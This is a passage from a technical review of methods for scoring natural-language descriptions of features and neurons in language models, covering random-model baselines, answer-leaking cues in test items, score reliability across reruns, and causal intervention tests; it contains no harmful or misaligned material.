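Heap and colleagues had expected random models to have simpler features, so they measured how many different tokens each feature fires on. They took the passages that activate a feature most and calculated the share pᵥ of its total activation that falls on each token v. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

which is zero if all the activation is on one token and rises as it spreads over more tokens.

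In the trained models, average entropy increased from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't increase in the same way. The table gives examples from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose randomised version kept the trained embeddings.

| Version | What the feature fires on | Entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
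|---|---|---|---|
| Random, layer 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, layer 8 | "spectrum" | 0.120 | 0.833 |
| Trained, layer 4 | "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers, mostly in street addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained, layer 20 | Parts of surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Noise control, layer 16 | No clear pattern | 0.583 | 0.472 |

Entropy can't replace a description score, because the noise control also had high entropy. Its features fired on many unrelated tokens. The trained model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that a short description covered the many different tokens they fired on. In the random models, features that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have lower scores.

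Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a preliminary measure, not a direct test of abstractness. Entropy can miss a feature's dependence on context. The "don't stop" feature from earlier fires on only one token, so its entropy is zero, the same as for a feature that fires on every "stop". But it fires only after "don't" or "won't", so unlike a simple token detector, it depends on an earlier word.

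The examples that Heap and colleagues published also include descriptions that seem wrong. One feature in a random model fires on the end of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted" in the passages they list, but its description is about the token "ol" and scored 0.926. Another fires on "times" in the listed passages, but its description is about "rise" and "lock" and scored 0.910. These descriptions might be right about other passages, since only a few are listed for each feature.

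The scorer may also have found the answers without much help from the description. In Paulo and colleagues' procedure, on which Heap and colleagues based theirs, a fuzzing scorer sees five passages at once. If the same word ending is marked in three of them, it stands out even to a scorer with the wrong description. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens.

### Whether high scores for an untrained model are a mistake

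Most descriptions of features in a random model could be accurate. If a feature fires on "record" and its description mentions "record", a high fuzzing score is correct. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs basic computation, by preserving or amplifying the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation faithfully.

The reply succeeds if the score is only meant to measure whether a description predicts when a feature fires, because randomising the model doesn't prevent such predictions and so needn't lower the score. But researchers also use average scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Randomising the model removes what it learned, yet the average score hardly changed in the largest Pythia model. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to this second use. They argue that a high average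 score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them in trained models.

Results from other models suggest that trained and random networks aren't always hard to tell apart. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that description scores effectively separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with the larger gaps in their own smallest models. They also cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because any particular concept is rare in it, and this sparsity lines up with meaning. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

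Researchers can learn more by comparing the scores of a trained and a random model than from the trained model's score alone. Suppose the descriptions of an autoencoder's features have an average score of 0.85. If the same procedure gives 0.60 on a randomised copy of the model, training has made the features much easier to describe. If it gives 0.84, the 0.85 average is no evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned, even if every description is true.

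### Scoring without the description

The examples with the wrong word endings make it unclear how much of a score depends on the description. In Chen's study of Neuronpedia, a rule that only checked whether the centre token was marked did better on stored fuzzing tests than the language models that had scored them. The site had cut firing passages to 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the centre token. The centre token was therefore nearly always marked in firing passages, but it was rarely marked in non-firing ones.

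The number of marks also revealed the answer, because non-firing passages averaged 3.6 marks and firing ones 1.9. Chen found similar cues in other collections of test items, including those built by delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released.

| Test items | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | "Yes" if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
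| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | "Yes" unless the number of marks matches the non-firing passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | The same rule about the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | "Yes" unless one particular position is marked | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

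The last row contains correlations, so its numbers aren't comparable with the others. The Gemma result comes from only 12 features.

Chen had to reconstruct Neuronpedia's marks and guess which version of the site's code had produced them. A wrong guess would affect where the marks fell in non-firing passages. When Chen assumed that they fell at random positions, the centre rule's score dropped to 0.880, which was not significantly better than the language models. The rule about the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions, so it is stronger evidence that the items gave away their answers.

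By default, the Delphi library also drew the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, and for every feature Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test examples had also appeared in the explainer's set. A description could be correct on those 10 because it summarised passages the explainer had already seen.

A rule's success doesn't prove that language models used the same cue. Chen found no sign that the models had followed the centre mark, but could check only 16 items per scorer. It is still unclear whether they used the number of marks. Paulo and colleagues' random descriptions provide some evidence that scorers don't simply follow the marks regardless of the description, because a scorer that did so would have done well on random descriptions too, and those scored 0.51. This argument assumes that their test items contained similar cues. It also can't rule out that a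 cue helps a scorer that has a vague but relevant description.

The remedy is to give both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks. Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½(1 + d)

where d measures how different the marks are in firing and non-firing passages, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If 90% of non-firing passages had exactly four marks and only 10% of firing ones did, a rule that rejected passages with four marks would score 0.9. If the marks in non-firing passages followed the same distribution as those in firing ones, d would be 0 and no such rule could beat 0.5 on average. Chen derived this method but didn't build a test with it.

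### Finding the passage and finding the token

Top-and-random sampling can cause a similar problem in simulation tests, even though they have no marks. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Chen tried a rule that predicted equal activity on every token of the first five passages and none on the rest. The rule's average simulation score was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 neurons.

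Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so it wasn't a planned test. GPT-4 also had no access to the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used the rule. But the result shows that a predictor can beat GPT-4's score without any information about which token makes a neuron fire. It only has to separate passages with a lot of activation from passages with little.

A simulation score pools the tokens of all the passages into one correlation, so it rewards two abilities: finding the right passages and finding the right tokens inside them. Chen separates these with the formula

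r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the within-passage part. To calculate r_w, the researcher subtracts each passage's average real and predicted activations from those of its tokens, then correlates the two sets of differences. The second term is the between-passage part, where r_b is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted averages. The values η² and η̂² are the shares of the variation in the real and predicted activations that come from differences between passages.

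Suppose a test contains two four-word passages, with each word counted as one token. In "The rain won't stop", the "don't stop" feature has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8. In "The bakery opens early", all four are 0. A scorer correctly predicts no activity in the bakery sentence, but in the first sentence it predicts 4 on both "won't" and "stop". The calculation is as follows:

- Differences between passages account for one-seventh of the variation in the real activations and one-third of the variation in the predicted ones, so η² = 1/7 and η̂² = 1/3.
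- The passage averages are 2 and 0 in both cases, so r_b = 1 and the between-passage part is √(1/7 × 1/3) = 0.218.
- After subtracting the averages, the correlation r_w is 0.577, so the within-passage part is 0.577 × √(6/7) × √(2/3) = 0.436.

The simulation score is the sum of the two parts, 0.655, and a third of it comes from predicting activity in the right sentence. A predictor that gave every word in the first sentence the same value would have no within-passage part, but it would still score 0.378. This score is η, the highest a predictor can get without distinguishing between tokens in the same passage.

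Across OpenAI's 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score of 0.160. GPT-4 still had some ability to find the right tokens, since its average within-passage correlation was 0.143, which is small but above zero. But the overall score doesn't show how much token-level skill contributed to it.

On the same descriptions and passages, the commercial model Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. When the score is split, about 0.027 of that lead comes from the between-passage part and only 0.010 from the within-passage part, so Jev was mainly better at recognising which passages contained activity. Jev had no detectable lead when Chen compared how well the two models ranked tokens by activation, instead of using ordinary correlation. Jev's training data are also secret and may include some of OpenAI's results, which have been public since 2023.

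### A test without the position cue

To test whether scorers can use a description when token position doesn't help them, Chen built new passages for 49 of the GPT-2 Small features. The new test for each feature usually had five 64-token windows on which the feature fires and five random ones. Chen cut the firing windows at random points, so that the strongest activation was equally likely to be anywhere in the window. Even the best fixed position, which Chen picked after seeing the answers, then had an average simulation score of only 0.015.

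Jev scored 0.331 on these passages with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real description did better for 46 of the 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from the within-passage part. This is strong evidence that the descriptions contain information about which tokens make these features fire, and that a scorer can use it.

Jev's design and training data are both secret, so the evidence would be weaker if it depended only on Jev. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, the company that makes Jev. Chen also ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on the same passages, and it scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Two other open models, designed to choose among fixed answers as Jev does, did no better with real descriptions than with shuffled ones on OpenAI's neurons. A score near zero can therefore mean that the scorer can't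 do the task, even if the description is good.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if, on the same items, it beats every rule that ignores the description, and if shuffling the descriptions removes that advantage. The first condition may be too strict for testing whether a scorer uses descriptions. On Neuronpedia's cropped passages, a rule that predicted activity only on the centre token had a simulation score of about 0.72, compared with 0.48 for Jev and 0.39 for Llama. Both models would fail the condition there, although results on the new passages show that both can use a description. Shuffling the descriptions tests this more directly. Comparing scores with fixed rules is still useful because it shows how high a score can be without any description.

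These cues would do the most harm if they changed which features or descriptions rank highest. Chen planned a test for this in advance and didn't find such an effect. Jev's scores were lower on the new passages than on the cropped ones for 44 of 49 features, but the two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly (Spearman correlation 0.73). The cropped scores correlated more strongly with the new scores than with the centre rule's performance on each feature.

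The test may miss a moderate distortion. When Chen ran it on artificial scores that mixed the centre rule's results with Jev's scores on the new passages, it detected a problem only once the centre rule made up about 60% of the mixture. The test also covered only one scorer and one autoencoder, and the new passages differed from the old ones in length and in their proportion of firing examples. This experiment therefore can't establish whether the published rankings of features are sound.

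The position cue clearly affected a scorer that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's data. Using descriptions and cropped passages for 360 features, this small model learned to predict which tokens a feature fires on. It scored 0.526 on 100 other features, while an identical model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new passages, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193. A laboratory that trains its own scorer to save money could therefore get one that has mostly learned where the answers appear in the test items.

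## Whether scores repeat when the evaluation is rerun

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A reliable measurement isn't necessarily valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is meant to. Head circumference, for example, is easy to measure reliably but is a poor measure of intelligence. Similarly, a scorer that has learned where the answers appear can give the same grades on every run, even if those grades are wrong.

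An unreliable score can't be very valid, though. Suppose a feature's score is

X = T + E

where T is a stable part that belongs to the feature and E is an error that changes from run to run and is unrelated to anything else. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part, ρ = Var(T)/Var(X). Because E correlates with nothing, the score's correlation with any other property can be at most √ρ. A score with a reliability of 0.18 therefore has a correlation of at most 0.42 with how well the description really fits the feature.

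### Changing one part of the evaluation at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features after changing one part of the evaluation. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Gemini Flash, a Google model, graded the descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The researchers varied four things:

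- **Corpus:** They took passages from the Pile (the mixed collection of text on which the autoencoders were trained), general web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** Five times, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that activate a feature most, then produced a new description and new scores.
- **Explainer:** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
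- **Paraphrase:** They scored the original description and three rewordings of it on the same passages.

They estimated reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC),

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeated scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. In the table, the value for Pythia-160M comes before the one for Apertus-8B.

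| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to its simulation and detection scores. This is good evidence that scores on these two tests depend on the description's meaning, as long as the passages stay the same. Gemini Flash both wrote and graded the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look more stable, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar values on Pythia-160M (0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection).

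Drawing new passages had a much larger effect. One Pythia-160M feature got nearly the same description in all five draws. In three of them the wording was "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The difference must have come mainly from the passages. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time.

### Reading the low values

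The ICC estimate for simulation is negative, which happens when the features' average scores are closer together than the variation within each feature would lead us to expect. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret it as meaning that repeated draws rank features less consistently than chance, but the ICC estimates a share of variance, and a true share can't be negative. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, which compared two AI raters, also found negative values and explicitly rejects the "worse than chance" reading. Its raters had put nearly everything at the top of the scale, so there was little variation to detect.

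The explanation is different for simulation. The average score across all the Pythia-160M features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws, so most features scored higher or lower together in some draws. A shared shift lowers the ICC because it adds to the variation within each feature without moving the features' averages apart. In the algebra example, four of the five simulation scores were within 0.1 of the average for their draw.

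The cause of these shifts is unclear, but the features probably didn't cause them. The five averages came in the same order on Apertus-8B, which would happen by chance only one time in 120. The shifts may have arisen because each draw picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 passages.

For the draws, Van der Ben and colleagues used a one-way ICC, which treats shared shifts as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version "invalid and misleading" when measurements shift systematically, and recommend comparing it with versions that handle shifts differently. Assuming every draw covered the same features, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with the shifts removed, gives an ICC for simulation of about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. The scores are therefore still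 unreliable, even though the negative values are misleading.

These results may not apply to every kind of simulation test. The paper describes its simulation test as predicting activation token by token, but the prompt in its appendix asks for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, they computed each correlation from far fewer numbers than in an ordinary simulation test, so the correlations would probably vary more.

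An ICC can also be low because features barely differ in score. If the features in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same amount of noise would give an ICC of 0.2 instead of 0.8. *The reliability paradox* describes a similar problem in psychology, where tasks that produce a robust average effect can distinguish poorly between people.

Each detection test used ten firing and ten non-firing passages, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. Within each draw on Pythia-160M, the standard deviation of scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer could change which of two typical features scored higher. Average fuzzing scores on that model were between 0.53 and 0.57 in every experiment, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A fuzzing test that separates good descriptions from bad ones more clearly might also be more reliable.

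Longer tests and repeated draws can reduce this noise. If the errors in different draws are independent, averaging k scores with reliability ρ gives a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For detection on Pythia-160M, where ρ is 0.178, averaging five draws would give a reliability of about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws.

### Stable averages and changing rankings

Average scores can hide this instability. If one feature's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while another's rises from 0.6 to 0.8, their order reverses but their average stays at 0.7. With hundreds of features, independent errors mostly cancel in the average. The average detection score on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63 across the five draws, although the ICC was 0.18. Simulation was an exception because the shared shifts also changed its average.

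To measure changes in the rankings, van der Ben and colleagues compared the k highest-scoring features in each pair of runs. If A and B are the two lists, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with five features in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Random lists from a pool of N features have an expected overlap of about k/(2N − k), and dividing the observed overlap by this value gives the lift. A lift of 1 means that the lists agree no more than random ones would.

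For the ten best features on simulation, the lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B, so two top-ten lists shared less than one feature on average. A shift that moves every feature equally can't change a ranking, so this low overlap is better evidence of unreliability than the negative ICCs. For detection, the lift was 2.09 and 0.99, respectively. The detection scale was so coarse that many features probably tied, so these lists may also depend on how the researchers broke ties. Between paraphrases, the lift for simulation on Pythia-160M was 28, or seven shared features out of ten.

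An average score over hundreds of features can be repeatable even when the individual scores are too noisy to identify the ten best features. Someone who selects high-scoring features to study or to change the model's behaviour needs the rankings to be stable.

Descriptions can be worded similarly even when their scores are unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the similarity of each feature's descriptions with an embedding model. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 between draws and 0.85 between explainers, yet simulation scores were much less reliable between draws than between explainers. The similarity measure may also be too lenient. One Apertus-8B feature had descriptions about headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly code, depending on the corpus, and their similarity was still 0.81. But even identically worded descriptions can get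 different scores, as the algebra feature shows.

### Different corpora and the interpretability illusion

A feature might respond to different things in different kinds of text, so a low ICC between corpora doesn't necessarily mean the scoring is at fault. One Pythia-160M feature got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code. Their simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so each description may be right for its own corpus. Another feature scored 0.81 on the Pile, with a description about products and services, but 0.44 on Wikipedia, with one about disclosures and directives. That feature could be specialised or polysemantic, or the Wikipedia description could be bad.

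Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't fully explain the inconsistent scores, because they also occurred between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. They cite a top-ten lift of 0.68 for simulation on this pair, but their results table gives that figure for all four corpora on Pythia-160M, so it is unclear how inconsistent the scores were between the Pile and C4. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so the inconsistency could come from the same noise as in the redraws.

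Researchers had found a similar problem with corpora before language models wrote the descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and looked at the ten from each dataset that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one dataset could have mistaken a clear pattern in it for the neuron's general meaning.

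Other neurons had the same problem. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in the model's internal state produced patterns in 82% of cases, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of its internal space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to come from one small cluster within a dataset and share a subject, which may have little to do with the direction itself. The annotators also varied widely in how many patterns they found, so they may have imagined some.

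For some neurons, though, certain words became steadily more or less common in all four datasets as activation increased, a trend that was hard to see in the top ten sentences. The study used one activation per sentence and human judgement rather than description scores, so its numbers don't apply to autoencoder features. Its recommendation to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies.

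### How noise limits agreement between scorers

Unreliable scores also limit how closely two scorers can appear to agree. Suppose two scores have reliabilities ρ_X and ρ_Y, and the correlation between their stable parts is r_true. If their errors are independent, the errors cancel out on average in the covariance but still increase the variance of each score. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast genes, uses this to derive a formula that can be written as

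r_observed = r_true √(ρ_X ρ_Y)

Two scores with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 have an expected correlation of at most √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.45, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

This limit doesn't apply directly to published correlations between scorers. With the reliabilities for redrawn passages on Pythia-160M, the limit on the correlation between detection and fuzzing scores would be 0.25, but Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73. Their tests used 200 passages per feature, so their scores were probably more reliable. Their scorers also graded the same descriptions, so the errors weren't independent. If the explainer happens to be given unrepresentative passages and writes a bad description, both scores fall. Test passages that happen to be easy also raise both scores when the scorers share them.

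*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it. When the errors have a correlation of r_error with each other, the formula becomes

r_observed = r_true √(ρ_X ρ_Y) + r_error √((1 − ρ_X)(1 − ρ_Y))

With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 and an error correlation of 0.5, the limit rises from 0.45 to about 0.72. A high correlation between two scorers could therefore be partly due to shared errors.

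Researchers could remove much of this shared error by giving each scorer a different set of passages and a description written from a different draw. They could then estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(ρ_X ρ_Y), but this estimate is unstable when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

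### Comparing autoencoders and reporting stability

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences in published scores may reflect how researchers ran the evaluation rather than which autoencoder is better. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 50% of the variance they analysed to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to autoencoder design. The largest share for design was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B. These percentages depend on the choices they compared. For example, including code among the corpora probably increased the corpus share.

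On Apertus-8B, their main autoencoder had an average detection score of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for each of the other two designs. But in the experiment on explainers, the same autoencoder averaged 0.62, even though the corpus, explainer and scorer were the same. Its apparent advantage over the other designs may therefore have come from which features each experiment included.

The study used a single scorer and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 features per condition, and its researchers don't claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers or autoencoder designs. *C²R* (2026) compared two scorers, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, on a test similar to detection. Their scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder. Switching scorers therefore changed the ranking of features fairly little, but both models come from OpenAI, and a correlation doesn't show whether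 one gives higher scores than the other.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking stability before using description scores to compare autoencoders. Researchers would rerun the evaluation while varying one factor, preferably the draw, because it is easy to repeat and often causes the most instability. They would then calculate the ICC and the top-k lift, and treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. The five draws on Pythia-160M took about 6,000 language-model calls.

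They also recommend that every paper report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer, its prompt and the mix of passages that do and don't activate the feature, all of which can change a score. Researchers should report these and the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same feature, because a low intraclass correlation (ICC) can result either from noisy scores or from features whose scores barely differ.

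## Whether descriptions predict the effects of changing a feature

A description can predict when a feature fires, and get the same score on every run, without indicating how the feature affects the model's output. That effect also depends on the feature's outgoing weights. To measure it, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs and compare the result with the model's normal output. FADE's faithfulness measure does this, unlike most of the scores covered so far.

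### Three ways to change a feature

Suppose a model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and one of its neurons has the description "years". A researcher could test the neuron's role in three ways.

| Experiment | What the researcher does to the neuron | Result that would link it to years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets its activation to zero or to its average | The model no longer answers "2024" |
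| Steering | Raises its activation while the model writes freely | The model writes about years more often |
| Interchange intervention | Gives it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" | The model answers "2001" |

A wrong answer after ablation shows that the model depends on the neuron, but the neuron might serve a more general purpose than representing years, such as handling grammar. Steering shows what the neuron promotes, but a very high activation can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. An interchange intervention inserts a value that the model produced, and it tests a more specific prediction, because the model is unlikely to answer "2001" unless that value encodes the year.

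For a base prompt b and a source prompt s, the claim that neuron a carries the concept can be written as

M with a set to a(s), run on b = M run on s

where a(s) is the neuron's activation on the source prompt and both sides stand for the model's answer. The claim has to hold for every pair of prompts in the test.

### A causal test of GPT-4's descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied interchange interventions to GPT-2 XL, using the descriptions GPT-4 had written for OpenAI. The researchers chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of these descriptions, or 27%. They wrote two tasks for each concept and checked that GPT-2 XL could do them.

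| Concept | Share of descriptions | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" → "3.2" |
| Verbs | 9% | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also" → "played" |
| Locations | 4% | "The capital of Canada is" → "Ottawa" |
| Names of people | 1% | "Alice didn't come because" → "she" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" → "Thursday" |
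| Plurals | 0.1% | "We saw the trees, which" → "were" |

Each task had 256 random pairs of base and source prompts. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the changed model gives the source prompt's answer. For example, if the source prompt is about France and the base prompt is about Canada, the model should answer "Paris".

The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways and, for each ranking, changed groups of neurons from the top 1% up to all of them. One ranking was random, one used GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, and one used token correlation, which favours neurons that fire strongly on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and weakly on the others.

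Neurons chosen by token correlation had by far the largest effects. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about the same effect as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they had larger effects than random neurons but much smaller effects than those chosen by token correlation. Someone using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would therefore usually do about as well by picking at random.

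Token correlation also depends only on when neurons fire, so this result suggests that GPT-4's descriptions had lost most of the useful information, not that firing is uninformative about effects. The descriptions' low precision and recall fit this explanation. The comparison favoured token correlation, though, because the researchers measured it on the test prompts themselves. The descriptions were also unlikely to work for rare concepts. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and on average only about 19 of them would have descriptions that mention time, so a group of 64 would consist mostly of other neurons. But rarity can't explain the poor result for verbs, which 9% of the descriptions mention.

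### Whether neurons were the wrong unit

One reply is that the problem was with single neurons rather than with their descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* itself provides evidence for this, as it found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. Changing every neuron in the first layer had strong effects, but in middle and later layers, getting strong effects required changing several consecutive layers together. Even in the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons with the highest token correlation, or about 1,280 neurons. If a concept is spread this widely, a description of one neuron can be accurate without predicting the effect of changing that neuron alone.

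The reply explains why changing single neurons failed, but not why the descriptions ranked neurons so badly. All three rankings covered the same neurons, and the researchers changed them in groups of the same size. Token correlation still did much better, so the descriptions must have been at fault too.

More recent work supports the idea that groups of neurons are better units for controlling a model. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds each feature from a small set of neurons that fire together. These features steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than autoencoder features did. They also beat a strong baseline that steers along the difference between the model's average states with and without a concept. But better steering doesn't guarantee that the features' descriptions are better. Autoencoder features also combine many neurons,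 and descriptions of when they fire still don't reliably predict their effects.

### Putting predicted activations into the model

OpenAI's 2023 study had its own causal test, ablation scoring, in which the researcher runs the model with a neuron's simulated activations in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

where m(x) is the model's normal prediction for the next token at each position in a text x. The other two terms are its predictions when neuron n has the simulated activations s(x) or its average activation μ. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. If the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 on average and the constant average changes it by 0.008, the score is 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and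 one that is no better than the constant scores 0.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI considered simulation scores a reasonable proxy for ablation scores and mostly used them instead, because ablation scoring takes much more computation. This is compatible with the poor results of the interchange interventions, because ablation scoring still measures how well a description predicts when the neuron fires, with more weight given to mistakes that affect the output. If a description predicted the full-stop neuron's activations perfectly, its ablation score would be 1 whether the neuron promoted capital letters or counted sentences. The score is also hard to interpret for a neuron that barely affects the output, because it is then a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

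### Intervention scoring

The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues proposed does grade a claim about a feature's effect. For each prompt, the model writes one continuation normally and another with the feature changed. A scorer model reads each continuation and calculates the probability of the description as an account of what the passage contains more of than usual. The score is

S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

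where z is the description, i is text written with the change and g is text written without it. If the description is "fruits and vegetables" and its average log-probability is −6 after the changed text and −9 after the normal text, the score is 3.

Comparisons between features are fair only if the changes are equally strong. A large enough change can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and that output is easy to describe even if the feature has no clear role in normal use. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of a change as

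σ = E[D_KL(p ‖ p′)]

where p and p′ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. They adjusted the increase in each feature's activation until σ was within about 10% of a chosen value.

The experiments used autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. The explainer wrote each description from ten prompts on which the feature fires and the tokens whose probabilities rose most when the researchers changed the feature. In layer 32, these descriptions scored higher than both shuffled descriptions and descriptions of features from a random autoencoder. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those are closer to the output, but the random autoencoder's features scored badly even there.

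One feature in layer 32 makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and the passages before those words share no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, compared with a median of about 0.74 in the main experiments. A researcher who kept only features with high detection scores would probably discard it, even though its effect is easy to describe.

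Paulo and colleagues suspected that other features with low scores were similar. In layer 32, they found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, meaning that features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. Early layers showed little correlation, and nearly all their features had low intervention scores.

Fuzzing graded a description written from the passages that activate a feature, while intervention scoring graded a different description, written from how the output changed when researchers altered the feature. The correlation between the two scores therefore doesn't show that accurate descriptions of when a feature fires are bad at predicting its effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) nevertheless cites the result as evidence that descriptions based on activating passages correlate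 negatively with features' causal roles. To test that claim, researchers would have to give the same description both kinds of score.

### Descriptions based on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, made that comparison. They described each feature in three ways:

- **MaxAct** is the usual method, in which the explainer sees passages that strongly activate the feature.
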